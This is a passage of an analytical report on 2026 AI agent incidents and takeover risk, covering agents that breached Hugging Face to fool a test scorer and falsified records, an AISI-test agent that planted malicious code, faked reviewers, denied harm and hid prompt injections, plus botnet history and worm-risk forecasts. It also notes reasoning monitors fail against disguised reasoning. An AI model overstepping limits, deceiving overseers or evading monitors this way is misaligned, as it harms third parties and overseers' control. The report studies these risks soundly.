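Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an independent evaluator, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. Around 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share models and data. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public.

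The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They then gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's network. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code at Hugging Face.

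Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer of their test. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their marks. Early accounts had held that the agents wanted the answers to the test, and Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face in July as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

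Some agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the others. One agent hesitated because the attack was unauthorised, then continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined in. A few refused, and some deliberately disrupted the transfer of private data.

Wijk and colleagues had more material than they could read in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that its analysis was misleading. The agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of their records, apparently as small tests. The main events are well established, because the messages survive and OpenAI and Hugging Face both published accounts, but individual anecdotes are less certain.

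### The UK tests

Later in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem on a smaller scale. It was testing seven models on hacking exercises, with internet access enabled and the developers' filters against cyberattacks disabled. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

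In the most serious run, an agent apparently mistook a public software project for part of its exercise. It tried to add malicious code and invented people to vouch for it. When an outsider warned that the code was harmful, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to look innocent. The project's maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The agent also hid instructions where it expected other people's AI programming assistants to read and follow them. The model chose prompt injection as one way to complete an exercise that didn't mention it, whereas people wrote the attacks in the hijacking experiments. The attempts failed, but they are direct evidence that a model can decide on its own to try hijacking strangers' agents.

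Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate with any agent working on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts.

AISI attributes the overstepping partly to the difficulty of the exercise. In some runs, it had given the agent the wrong instructions, which made the exercise appear impossible. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly.

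### Misalignment or loopholes

Every laboratory case with a known setup involved weaker safeguards than the public gets. There are no reports of weaker safeguards in the two consumer cases.

| Case | Setting | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun, February | Ordinary use | None reported as switched off |
| ROME | Training | Not reported |
| Medicare portal, June | Developer's test run | Without a public model's usual safeguards |
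| Hugging Face, July | Developer's hacking test | Reduced, with GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber filters off |
| AISI, July | Government hacking test | Cyber filters off, internet access on |
| Gym, reported in August | Ordinary use | None reported as switched off |

OpenAI calls its agents' behaviour misaligned. CyberScoop reports that the company's technical report on the Hugging Face breach treats it as a failure of alignment as much as of security. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research sees the occurrence of such behaviour at several developers as a sign that the problem is hard to fix. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he points out that the companies have enormous financial reasons to fix it and still haven't.

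Bruce Schneier reads the UK tests differently. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, he concludes from the exact prompt, which AISI published, that the models broke no rules but found loopholes in them. He calls this "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish exactly as worded. AISI had given the agents internet access and had not specifically told them to leave real people alone. According to a reader's comment under his post, the prompt also told them not to give up if their first approach failed. Willison (2026) found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" in those conditions. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that an AI system hacks when asked to.

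The loophole reading fits the UK tests fairly well, but it leaves out that the agent evidently realized people would object. The agent planned to post a fake reviewer's comment a few minutes after its own, so that the two would look independent. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 often attacked even when it acknowledged that real people would be harmed.

The Hugging Face case is harder to explain this way, because the agents' instructions clearly limited them to the specified flaw, and they discussed that limit at length while looking for ways around it. Mitchell's remark also doesn't cover the agents researching medicine spending or cancer statistics, or the one booking a gym class, since nobody had asked them to hack.

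The evidence doesn't fit well with a publicity stunt, which some commentators suspected, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI has no model to sell, and Hugging Face disclosed its breach five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility.

The two main readings are partly compatible. A model that prioritizes passing a test over obeying its rules has a goal its developer didn't intend, so it is misaligned, but that goal may not extend beyond the test. The disagreement matters more for predicting what such a model would do next. If agents are only pursuing their tasks too literally, better instructions and an acceptable way to give up should prevent most of these incidents, and the misbehavior should end when the task does. To take over consumer agents, a model would need a goal that lasts much longer.

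The strongest hint of such a goal comes from Hugging Face. Within days, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. One wrote in its reasoning that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". An agent also kept a foothold on another company's cloud service, from which it could start later attacks. The agents had taken on each other's goals through shared messages, which Redwood Research had warned could happen between copies of a model. But the group's aim was still to cheat on a test, and its work on Hugging Face fell off sharply once many of the runs had ended.

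### What OpenAI changed

Ciaran Martin, who founded and formerly ran the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together quite different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, tests by Anthropic and Meta had internet access by accident, and AISI had allowed it on purpose. Martin said nobody was monitoring the agents in any of these cases.

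OpenAI already had a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, but had not used it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitor's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. By late August, the company required this monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

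OpenAI also began separating risky work from the internet and from its other networks, so that a model could no longer get out by compromising just one system. It quarantined the research model and temporarily stopped some training. New training exercises reward models for stopping when a task is broken and teach them to distrust instructions from agents without the authority to give them.

These measures address what went wrong in July, but the monitoring depends on models writing down what they are doing. The agents at Hugging Face did so freely. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed no sign of disguising their reasoning. The same monitor would have much more trouble with a model that disguised its reasoning.

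OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure on ExploitGym tasks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. This is the most relevant result for owners of hosted agents, because a vendor's finished product may be far safer than the same model in a laboratory. Self-hosted agents don't get this protection automatically, because software such as OpenClaw supplies its own instructions and controls. The result also comes from a hacking test, so it may not apply to everyday errands.

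### From these cases to a takeover

The takeover argument requires a model that will use access nobody meant it to have and try to direct other agents. Models did both in 2026. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* observes that across dozens of breaches, people set the objective and the agents improvised ways to achieve it. ROME may be an exception, although no one has shown that it had an objective of its own.

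None of these cases, and no others publicly reported up to early December, involved a model gathering consumer agents for a long-term goal of its own. The agents that cooperated at Hugging Face were mostly copies of one model, and many were trying to solve the same problem. A stranger's booking assistant would not have those reasons to help. It might still obey a false order, as the hesitant agent did when it received the go-ahead.

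The absence of such a case is more informative about hosted agents than about self-hosted ones. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching records of its own agents' work, and even then it took almost eight weeks. A vendor could search its hosted agents' records in the same way, if it keeps them. The records of self-hosted agents are scattered across their owners' machines, and nobody can search them all.

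## What the history of botnets shows

Consumer agents have been common for less than a year, but people have been taking over strangers' computers in large numbers for decades. In 1988, the Morris worm infected thousands of machines within a day, about a tenth of all those on the internet. This history is evidence about access to compromised computers, such as how long it lasts and who ends up using it, though it can't show what a misaligned model would try to do.

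| Case | Weakness | Peak size | Use | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, 2008 | Windows flaw with a fix available | 5 to 15 million computers | Selling fake antivirus software | Defenders cut off its creator in 2009; nearly a million machines still had it six years later |
| Emotet, 2014 | People tricked into installing it | Over 1.6 million computers | Access for other criminals | Police seized it in January 2021; it returned that November |
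| Mirai, 2016 | Default passwords | 600,000 cameras, routers and similar devices | Flooding websites with traffic | Fell to about 100,000 within three months |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Windows flaw with a fix available | 230,000 computers in seven hours | Ransom | A researcher triggered its off switch |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | The same flaw, and a Ukrainian accounting program | About 670,000 computers | Destroying data in Ukraine | Nobody stopped it in time |
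| Mozi, 2019 | Old flaws and weak passwords | 1.5 million devices over several years | Built for flooding attacks | Still spreading in 2025, two years after a kill switch |
| Volt Typhoon, exposed in 2023 | Outdated routers and other network equipment | Hundreds of routers | Access held in reserve | The FBI cleaned the routers; the hackers remained a threat |

These sizes are rough estimates. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history written for the US Department of Homeland Security, puts Conficker at 5 to 13 million computers after a year, while the security company F-Secure estimated a peak of 15 million. The NotPetya figure depends on one unnamed expert's estimate for Ukraine. The Mozi figure is a running total, so many fewer devices were infected at any one time.

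### Cleaning up takes years

The Conficker worm used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed four weeks before the worm appeared. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that about a third of Windows machines still lacked the fix in January 2009. Later versions of the worm also spread by guessing weak passwords and through USB sticks.

Every day, machines infected with the Conficker worm checked 250 web addresses for orders. The worm generated the addresses by a formula, and its creator needed to register only one of them. Researchers worked out the formula, and the Conficker Working Group, a coalition of companies and volunteers, began registering or blocking the addresses first. The creator lost contact with most of the machines, which kept trying the addresses while the defenders' servers recorded each attempt.

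The records of Conficker infections are unusually good evidence of how quickly people fix their computers, because the attackers had largely abandoned the botnet. The worm could still spread without their commands, so infections rose until about the end of 2010. They then fell by 37% a year in the median country. In many countries, old versions of Windows disappeared faster than Conficker did, so people with infected computers were probably slower than average to replace them.

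Several countries ran national campaigns in which internet providers told customers about infections and helped remove them. Asghari and colleagues found that the campaigns had no measurable effect on the rate of clean-up. Two North American providers said that some customers had ignored repeated warnings and others had caught the worm again soon after removing it. Differences in the use of unlicensed software and in general technical development explained 78% of the variation in how bad the infection became in each country. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates, so Asghari and colleagues recommend installing security fixes by default on every machine, licensed or not.

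Conficker's rate of decline provides a rough check on the earlier calculation about forgotten permissions. If a million permissions disappeared at Conficker's rate of 37% a year, about 630,000 would remain after one year and about 390,000 after two. That is more than would remain if owners revoked 5% a month, but after two years it is fewer than if half of the permissions belonged to people who never revoked anything. Conficker's decline was also fairly steady for several years, which would be surprising if a large share of the infected computers' owners had never done anything.

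Many Conficker infections probably ended only when somebody threw out the computer. The vendor of a hosted agent still holds the permissions a user granted it after the user replaces their laptop, so those permissions could last longer than Conficker did.

Mirai is a partial exception. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but a device that still had its default password could be reinfected within minutes. The botnet shrank from 600,000 devices in late November 2016 to about 100,000 in late February. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reports that some of the largest reductions were within single networks. Infections at Telefónica Colombia fell by 98.5% between September and February, which suggests that the company acted on behalf of tens of thousands of camera and router owners who had not stopped the infections themselves.

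### Who ends up using the access

In the takeover argument, one party obtains access and another later uses it, as criminals have done for years. Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details, and its operators later sold access to infected computers to other groups, who used it for data theft and extortion (Technology Magazine's *Emotet botnet malware taken down by global police sting*) without needing to know how to break into a computer.

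Conficker's creator apparently rented out the botnet. In April 2009, some infected machines installed another group's software, which sent spam and sold fake antivirus programs. The installer was set to remove itself on 3 May, which The Rendon Group takes as a sign of a short-term rental.

Mirai changed hands in another way, when its creator published the code on 30 September 2016 and rivals soon began running their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 separate groups of control servers, although they couldn't show that each had a different operator. Some versions shut down competitors' software on the devices they captured. By mid-October, newer botnets had overtaken the original.

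Unrelated intruders can also infect the same machine. Over six weeks in late 2014, about 15% of the internet addresses with a newer criminal program, GameoverZeus, also showed signs of Conficker. When Asghari and colleagues compared the addresses day by day, which reduces some counting errors, the overlap was 6%. That is still large for two infections that each affected a small share of internet users. Providers who ignored Conficker because nobody controlled it any more therefore left vulnerable machines for others to use.

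So a misaligned model with money might be able to buy access to agents that criminals had already hijacked, instead of hijacking them itself. A marketplace selling access to hijacked AI systems was operating in January 2026. The model would still need agents whose permissions were worth buying. These precedents also involve transfers between people within weeks or months, so they don't show that access would stay useful until a very different kind of AI arrived.

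### Why so much access did little harm

In 2009, one member of the Conficker Working Group considered Conficker "the most dangerous piece of malware we have ever faced". Researchers feared it would be used to attack critical infrastructure or the internet itself, but its worst known use was selling fake antivirus software for $50 to $100 a copy.

Nearly a million people bought the software, which police later linked to a $72 million fraud. Only about a million machines had the version of Conficker that installed it, and few of their owners would have paid, so many of the buyers must have got it some other way. Mirai's operators launched more than 15,000 attacks. One disrupted the internet company Dyn and many popular websites that relied on it, but many others targeted game servers.

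In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit, attribute Conficker's limited use to fear of prosecution. The Rendon Group considers other explanations: the Working Group's blocking may have worked, the publicity may have frightened the creator, or the creator may have been waiting for a buyer. It also notes that the creator didn't seem to be trying very hard to regain control.

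The threat of prison would not deter a misaligned model, though the risk of being discovered and shut down might. Technical blocking would work against a model as well as against a person, if defenders could find an equivalent point to block.

The labour required may also have limited what botnet operators did with their access. They have usually chosen uses that work the same way on every machine, such as sending spam or flooding a website. Searching a million people's files for something more valuable would have taken far too much work. A language model can read each mailbox and decide what to do with it, so access that was too much trouble for a criminal to exploit in 2009 might be worth using now.

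Attackers can also leave access unused because they are saving it for later. In February 2024, American security agencies and their allies warned that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group working for the Chinese state, had broken into the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications organisations. They judged that the group was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis and had been inside some networks for at least five years. China has denied involvement.

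Volt Typhoon is the clearest case of pre-positioned access. The hackers chose important targets and broke into them one at a time, rather than collecting millions of consumer devices. They routed their traffic through hundreds of home and small-office routers, most of them too old to receive security fixes, so that it seemed to come from ordinary American addresses. In December 2023, the FBI got a court's permission to delete the hackers' software from those routers. This removed their cover but left them with access to the networks they had already entered.

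The comparison suggests that a model preparing an attack on a power company might use hijacked consumer agents to hide its activity, though it would still need to get into the company's systems. Agents on home machines could relay its traffic, and agents with access to email could write to an employee from a friend's account, which would look less suspicious than mail from a stranger.

### Takedowns need something to seize

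Police brought down Emotet by taking over the servers that controlled it, after a two-year investigation (DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware*, 2021). Authorities from eight countries took part (Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action*, 2021). They then redirected infected machines to servers under police control (The Record's *Global Operation Takes Down Part of Emotet, ‘World’s Most Dangerous Malware’*). In April 2021, the police used those servers to uninstall Emotet.

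Even so, Emotet was spreading again by November 2021. Its operators rebuilt it partly through computers infected by another botnet, TrickBot. The police had removed the infection, but the people who knew how to run the operation were still available, and so were other compromised machines.

An earlier takedown failed within weeks. In late 2008, defenders cut off the control servers of Srizbi, a botnet of about 400,000 computers that sent spam. The security company FireEye then registered the addresses that the infected computers would contact next for instructions. After about two weeks, FireEye could no longer pay to register them, and the criminals regained control.

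The Conficker campaign lasted much longer, but it took an enormous amount of work. When the creator increased the number of possible addresses from 250 to 50,000 a day, the Working Group had less than three weeks to arrange blocking in more than 100 countries. It mostly succeeded, but two small errors in March 2009 let the creator update nearly a million machines to the version that later installed the fake antivirus software. Defenders who rely on blocking an attacker's orders have to block them every day, because getting through once may be enough for the attacker.

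The Mozi botnet has no central servers to seize. Each infected device keeps a list of up to 128 others and spreads the program itself. In late 2023, somebody, possibly Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities, sent the network an update designed to shut it down. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, still found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day in 2025. Earlier studies had found about 17,000 a day in 2022 and 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019. The studies used different methods, but the shutdown clearly did not eliminate Mozi.

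Nobody seems to be directing what remains of the botnet. Mohammed and colleagues found devices still looking for new victims and exploiting the same old flaws. A self-spreading program can therefore keep running after its owner loses interest, and *Personality Self-Replicators* raises the concern that agents might do the same. A program that could only copy itself would be a nuisance rather than a loss of control, but an agent with no owner could do more because the model behind it could choose new actions.

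### Worms that went further than their makers intended

WannaCry and NotPetya both used a hacking tool developed by the US National Security Agency. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017, and both attacks followed within about two months. North Korea apparently released WannaCry to raise money, and Russia released NotPetya to damage Ukraine.

WannaCry encrypted people's files and demanded payment to unlock them. Before encrypting anything, it checked whether a nonsense web address existed. A researcher noticed this and registered the address about seven hours into the attack, which stopped most of the remaining encryption. The number of infected computers had been doubling roughly every 1.2 hours. Another six hours at that rate would have brought the total to between 7 and 8 million, although the spread would have slowed as WannaCry ran out of vulnerable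 machines.

NotPetya's makers tried to confine the damage, with limited success. The worm first spread through an update to an accounting program common in Ukraine. It reached the Danish shipping company Maersk through one computer in Maersk's Ukrainian office. It also damaged companies in Russia, which its makers presumably had not wanted.

GovAI estimates that NotPetya caused roughly $10 billion of economic damage and WannaCry roughly $1 billion. The NotPetya estimate relies mainly on a study that added $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies to $7.3 billion in lost revenue among their customers. Rivals may have gained some of that revenue, which would make the total too high, but the study left out Ukrainian companies. A different method, which starts from the Ukrainian finance minister's estimate of national losses, gives $2.6 billion.

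The evidence on WannaCry's damage is weaker. Halstead and Righetti scaled up losses at English hospitals to estimate a total of about $1 billion. Their upper limit is about $4 billion, which assumes that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection. They think worst-case versions of the two worms could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion in 2017, but not necessarily today, because security has improved.

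These accidents and attacks were very costly, but people were still able to respond. Companies restored their computers, and Microsoft's fixes closed the flaw on machines that installed them. The cases also show that a worm's maker may not control how far it spreads. Someone who released a text worm among agents as a prank could hijack far more of them than planned. A misaligned model could make the same mistake and alert defenders before it was ready.

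### Why lone hackers stopped releasing big worms

Between 1998 and 2005, individuals often released worms that infected from thousands to tens of millions of computers. ILOVEYOU, which arrived by email in 2000, infected about 50 million. Halstead and Righetti use a list of 17 major worms compiled by researcher Tom Johansmeyer. Thirteen of them appeared before 2005, and only two, WannaCry and NotPetya, appeared after 2008.

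The list has weaknesses. A worm qualified only if someone had publicly claimed that it caused more than $800 million in damage, and many such claims came from consultancies that never explained their methods. It is also often unclear who was responsible. Of the 13 early worms, Halstead and Righetti confidently attribute three to individuals and tentatively attribute another five. But independent counts of infected computers confirm that many of the early worms were very large, and there is no obvious reason why exaggerated claims would have stopped in 2005.

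Better security is a convincing explanation for the decline. Most early worms arrived by email, and email providers became much better at filtering them. Microsoft began releasing fixes on a regular schedule in 2003, explicitly in response to worms. The following year, it changed Windows XP's default update settings, and the share of users with current software rose from 5% to 90%.

Worms also became harder to write. ILOVEYOU took one person an estimated two weeks. WannaCry and NotPetya each probably took people with the skills of a state agency at least a year, including the time spent developing the leaked tool they used. Halstead and Righetti call such a tool an "elite exploit" because it spreads without anyone clicking on anything, gives the attacker extensive control of the machine, and works against widely used software. They conclude that developing one is now the main obstacle, and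 they studied the question because AI might remove that obstacle. They surveyed experts before the most recent improvement in models' hacking abilities.

By 2016, personal computers had become hard targets, but the makers of cameras and routers had not adopted the protections that computer makers used. Mirai, which isn't among the 17 worms, infected these devices without an elite exploit by trying 62 default username and password combinations. Three young Americans later pleaded guilty to creating it.

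Early versions of OpenClaw, another new kind of product, repeated the old mistake of running without a password. The Windows XP example suggests that changing a default can protect far more people than advising them to change it themselves. This supports Zhang and colleagues' recommendation to turn OpenClaw's sandbox on by default. But defaults alone are not enough, since a third of Windows machines still lacked the fix for Conficker several years after Microsoft changed the update settings.

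### Where agents resemble a botnet

Self-hosted agents most closely resemble the devices in past botnets, because no vendor can repair them all at once. If a worm spread among these agents, some would probably still be infected years later, as some computers were with Conficker. As with Mirai, cleaning an agent without fixing the weakness that let the worm in would probably achieve little.

Censys has counted between 50,000 and 90,000 exposed OpenClaw control panels, which would be enough for a significant botnet by past standards. Mirai had 200,000 to 300,000 devices when it attacked Krebs on Security and the hosting company OVH in September 2016. But Mirai's operators had already taken over those devices, while most exposed agents presumably still follow their owners' instructions.

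Botnets have also been made up mostly of weak devices. More than half of the Mirai devices appeared to send less than 250 bytes a second when they scanned for new victims, so the botnet was powerful only because there were so many of them. Many OpenClaw agents run on cheap rented servers, which could send much more traffic than the cameras Mirai infected. Hijackers could use those servers for ordinary botnet purposes without accessing the owner's email.

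### Where the comparison breaks down

A hijacked agent can act with its owner's authority, whereas a hijacked camera provides a little bandwidth and perhaps a view inside a home. Ten thousand agents might therefore be more dangerous than a million cameras, depending on what their owners have connected to them.

Emotet is the nearest precedent for hijacking an agent that can send messages as its owner. It stole email conversations from infected computers and added replies with malicious attachments, which seemed to come from someone the recipient knew. A hijacked agent could send such replies from the owner's real account and continue the conversation if the recipient became suspicious.

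Hijacked agents would also be harder to detect. Every probe Mirai sent had an accidental signature: a number that is normally random matched the target's address. Antonakakis and colleagues used this signature to identify more than 116 billion Mirai probes. Conficker machines stood out because they looked up web addresses that almost nobody else would visit. A hijacked agent would visit its owner's usual websites, using the owner's valid login.

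Volt Typhoon is a better guide here than the large botnets. The American agencies reported that its hackers preferred stolen logins and the victims' own administrative software to malicious programs, which helped them stay hidden. Used patiently, this kind of access can evidently last for years, even in organisations with security staff. It is less certain that anyone could do this with a million agents at once, since Volt Typhoon's hackers paid close attention to a limited number of networks.

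Hosted agents should be much easier to shut down than a botnet, because the vendor can disconnect them all without outside help. The Conficker Working Group had to persuade domain registries around the world to help block orders to the infected machines, and it still couldn't clean those machines. Once a vendor had disconnected its hosted agents, none would keep running on neglected computers.

The same central control creates a danger that botnets never posed. Conficker had to find each vulnerable machine it infected, and at its peak it had infected about 0.1% of broadband subscribers in the median country, counting only machines online in a given hour. If a vendor installed a misaligned model, the model would reach all of the vendor's customers without having to search for vulnerable machines.

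NotPetya's first step was somewhat similar, because customers of the accounting program trusted the company that sent them the update. A Ukrainian official estimated that the attack wiped 10% of the country's computers. Victims noticed immediately because their computers stopped working. A misaligned model that kept booking flights correctly would give its vendor much less reason to look for a problem.

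The people who took down past botnets also gained nothing from them. The police could shut down Emotet without worrying about its customers. A vendor that suspected its new model was misaligned would have to disable a product that millions of people relied on, possibly on ambiguous evidence, and admit that its own tests had missed something. It could limit the disruption by going back to the previous model, if that model was still available and the vendor had good reason to trust it.

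## Expert estimates and the dispute over whether security weaknesses matter for loss of control

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how likely a misaligned model is to take over consumer agents. The closest thing is a survey about human attackers, in which GovAI asked how much more damage computer worms would do if AI made them much easier to write. Only part of the result applies to a misaligned model.

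### What GovAI asked

Halstead and Righetti ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700. Some were experts in cybersecurity and the effects of AI on it. The others were "superforecasters", people who have scored highly in tournaments for predicting world events. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters answered in July and August 2025. Only four experts and 13 superforecasters answered the second round in December and January.

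All respondents received a 16-page summary of the research, without GovAI's own estimates, and considered two scenarios. In one, AI stopped improving. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 had found that the best AI models enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit, the kind of tool behind WannaCry and NotPetya, in three months of full-time work. Respondents also had to assume that anyone could download these models and that they had no safeguards.

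Halstead and Righetti then asked how likely a worm was to cause at least $10 billion of damage during 2026. With the improved AI, the median expert's estimate was 41%, or 3.5 times the estimate without it. The median superforecaster's was 15%, or three times the estimate without it. These multiples imply that the estimates without the improved AI were about 12% for experts and 5% for superforecasters. Only NotPetya has done roughly that much damage since 2009, which is one attack in 17 years, or about 6% a year. The superforecasters' estimate without the improved AI was therefore close to the historical rate, and the experts' was about twice that rate.

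The two groups agreed much more closely on the size of the increase than on the level of risk, and the same is true of their estimates of total damage from worms in 2026. The median expert's estimate rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion, and the median superforecaster's from $10 billion to $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti consider the starting figures implausible, because past worms suggest an expected cost of around $1 billion a year.

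With so few respondents, one or two people could have changed these results. Halstead and Righetti asked about the $10 billion worm only in the first round, so the expert median comes from eight people at most. They recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the research. The respondents couldn't discuss their answers. Nobody can check the forecasts against events either, because the forecasts depend on a study result that nobody had obtained by the end of 2025.

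### What carries over to a misaligned model

GovAI also estimated the risk in a second way, by breaking it into parts. For each of five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states, Halstead and Righetti multiplied the probability that the attackers could launch a destructive worm by the probability that at least one of them would be willing to. If the results are p₁ to p₅, the probability of at least one attack in a year is

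1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅).

Multiplying this by the damage from an attack gives the expected cost. By this method, the improved AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to that cost.

In principle, a misaligned model could be added to the formula as a sixth attacker. Hacking tests would give some evidence of its capability. Its willingness would be much harder to estimate, because Halstead and Righetti based their estimates of willingness on the motives of past attackers and on deterrents such as prosecution. For a model, willingness would be the probability that it has a harmful goal and acts on it, which nobody knows how to measure well. Damage in dollars is also the wrong measure of a loss of control, since a worm can destroy $10 billion worth of data without giving anyone lasting power.

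The survey also left out the attacks that would most resemble a takeover of consumer agents. Halstead and Righetti excluded worms that can rewrite their own code after release, as well as botnets, which they expected to do less damage than worms that destroy data.

Other estimates of AI-assisted hacking have the same limitation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, all of which involve people misusing AI. Nine experts gave estimates for one kind of attack, discussed their disagreements and then revised their estimates. The study also used language models to simulate experts and produce estimates at scale, and these often predicted smaller effects than the human estimates did. In seven of the nine cases, the AI of the time increased the expected damage. Murray and colleagues advise against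 using their exact numbers to make decisions.

*Personality Self-Replicators* offers the closest thing to an estimate for agents acting on their own, a guess of under 20%. This is one person's opinion, and it covers agents that copy themselves, whether or not they also take over other people's agents.

### Why the survey's dates now look too late

The survey also asked when AI would become good enough to make the second scenario real. Halstead and Righetti report median answers of 2031 for the experts and 2029 for the superforecasters. Elsewhere they give 2032 and 2030 for the first round. They now think these dates look too late, because the respondents answered before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026.

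Anthropic had asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write working attacks on flaws in the Firefox browser, and the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos succeeded 181 times with the same flaws. It also found a way to take complete control of servers running the FreeBSD operating system without anyone clicking anything. FreeBSD is too uncommon for this to count as an elite exploit, which by GovAI's definition must work on more than 10 million systems.

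These results don't meet the survey's condition because expert teams with very large computing budgets obtained them, whereas the survey asked about moderately skilled hackers working alone. Anthropic had also not released Mythos to the public without strong safeguards against hacking. But Halstead and Righetti can't rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would meet the condition.

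### How close open-weight models are

Open-weight models matter to the takeover argument because nobody can cut off a model that runs on its user's computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the hacking ability of open-weight models with that of closed models, which people can use only through the developer. The best open-weight models of mid-2026 performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

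The shorter gap comes from 70 separate hacking tasks, on which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. The longer gap comes from a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it used fewer simulations. It also warns that the gap might not stay this small, since open-weight developers had not yet matched the large improvements that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought in April.

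Open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far, but that may not matter to a hijacker that could run about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.6.

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. A joint team from the British institute and its American counterpart found that K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In one test, the team gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code on the target, while K3 managed none. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best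 models.

K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI / CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gets it into the network first and directs it to attack. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* adds that K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2, which would matter in a campaign lasting days.

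The next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was much better at hacking, even though Moonshot had tried to limit this by removing hacking material from the model's training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 33.3% for K3, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). A version trained with the hacking material solved 90.5%, so removing it roughly doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, solved 85.7%.

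*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot appears to have met this aim, since it reports that the best closed models are still ahead. But the takeover argument needs only a model good enough to hijack poorly protected agents, a much lower standard.

Moonshot's test and the government test of K3 use different tasks, so the 81% doesn't show how K3.1 Pro would do on the Chrome flaws. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models in general ability on 3 December, but how far it trails them at hacking is unclear.

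GovAI's respondents also considered a policy that would give selected defenders a powerful model four months before its open release. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought this would reduce the risk of a very damaging worm, but several respondents doubted that four months was long enough. Closed models are now far enough ahead of open-weight models to give defenders roughly the same head start without any policy, provided the defenders can get access to the closed models and use the time. OpenClaw users who never change their settings would gain very little from this head start.

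### Would a dangerous model need weak security?

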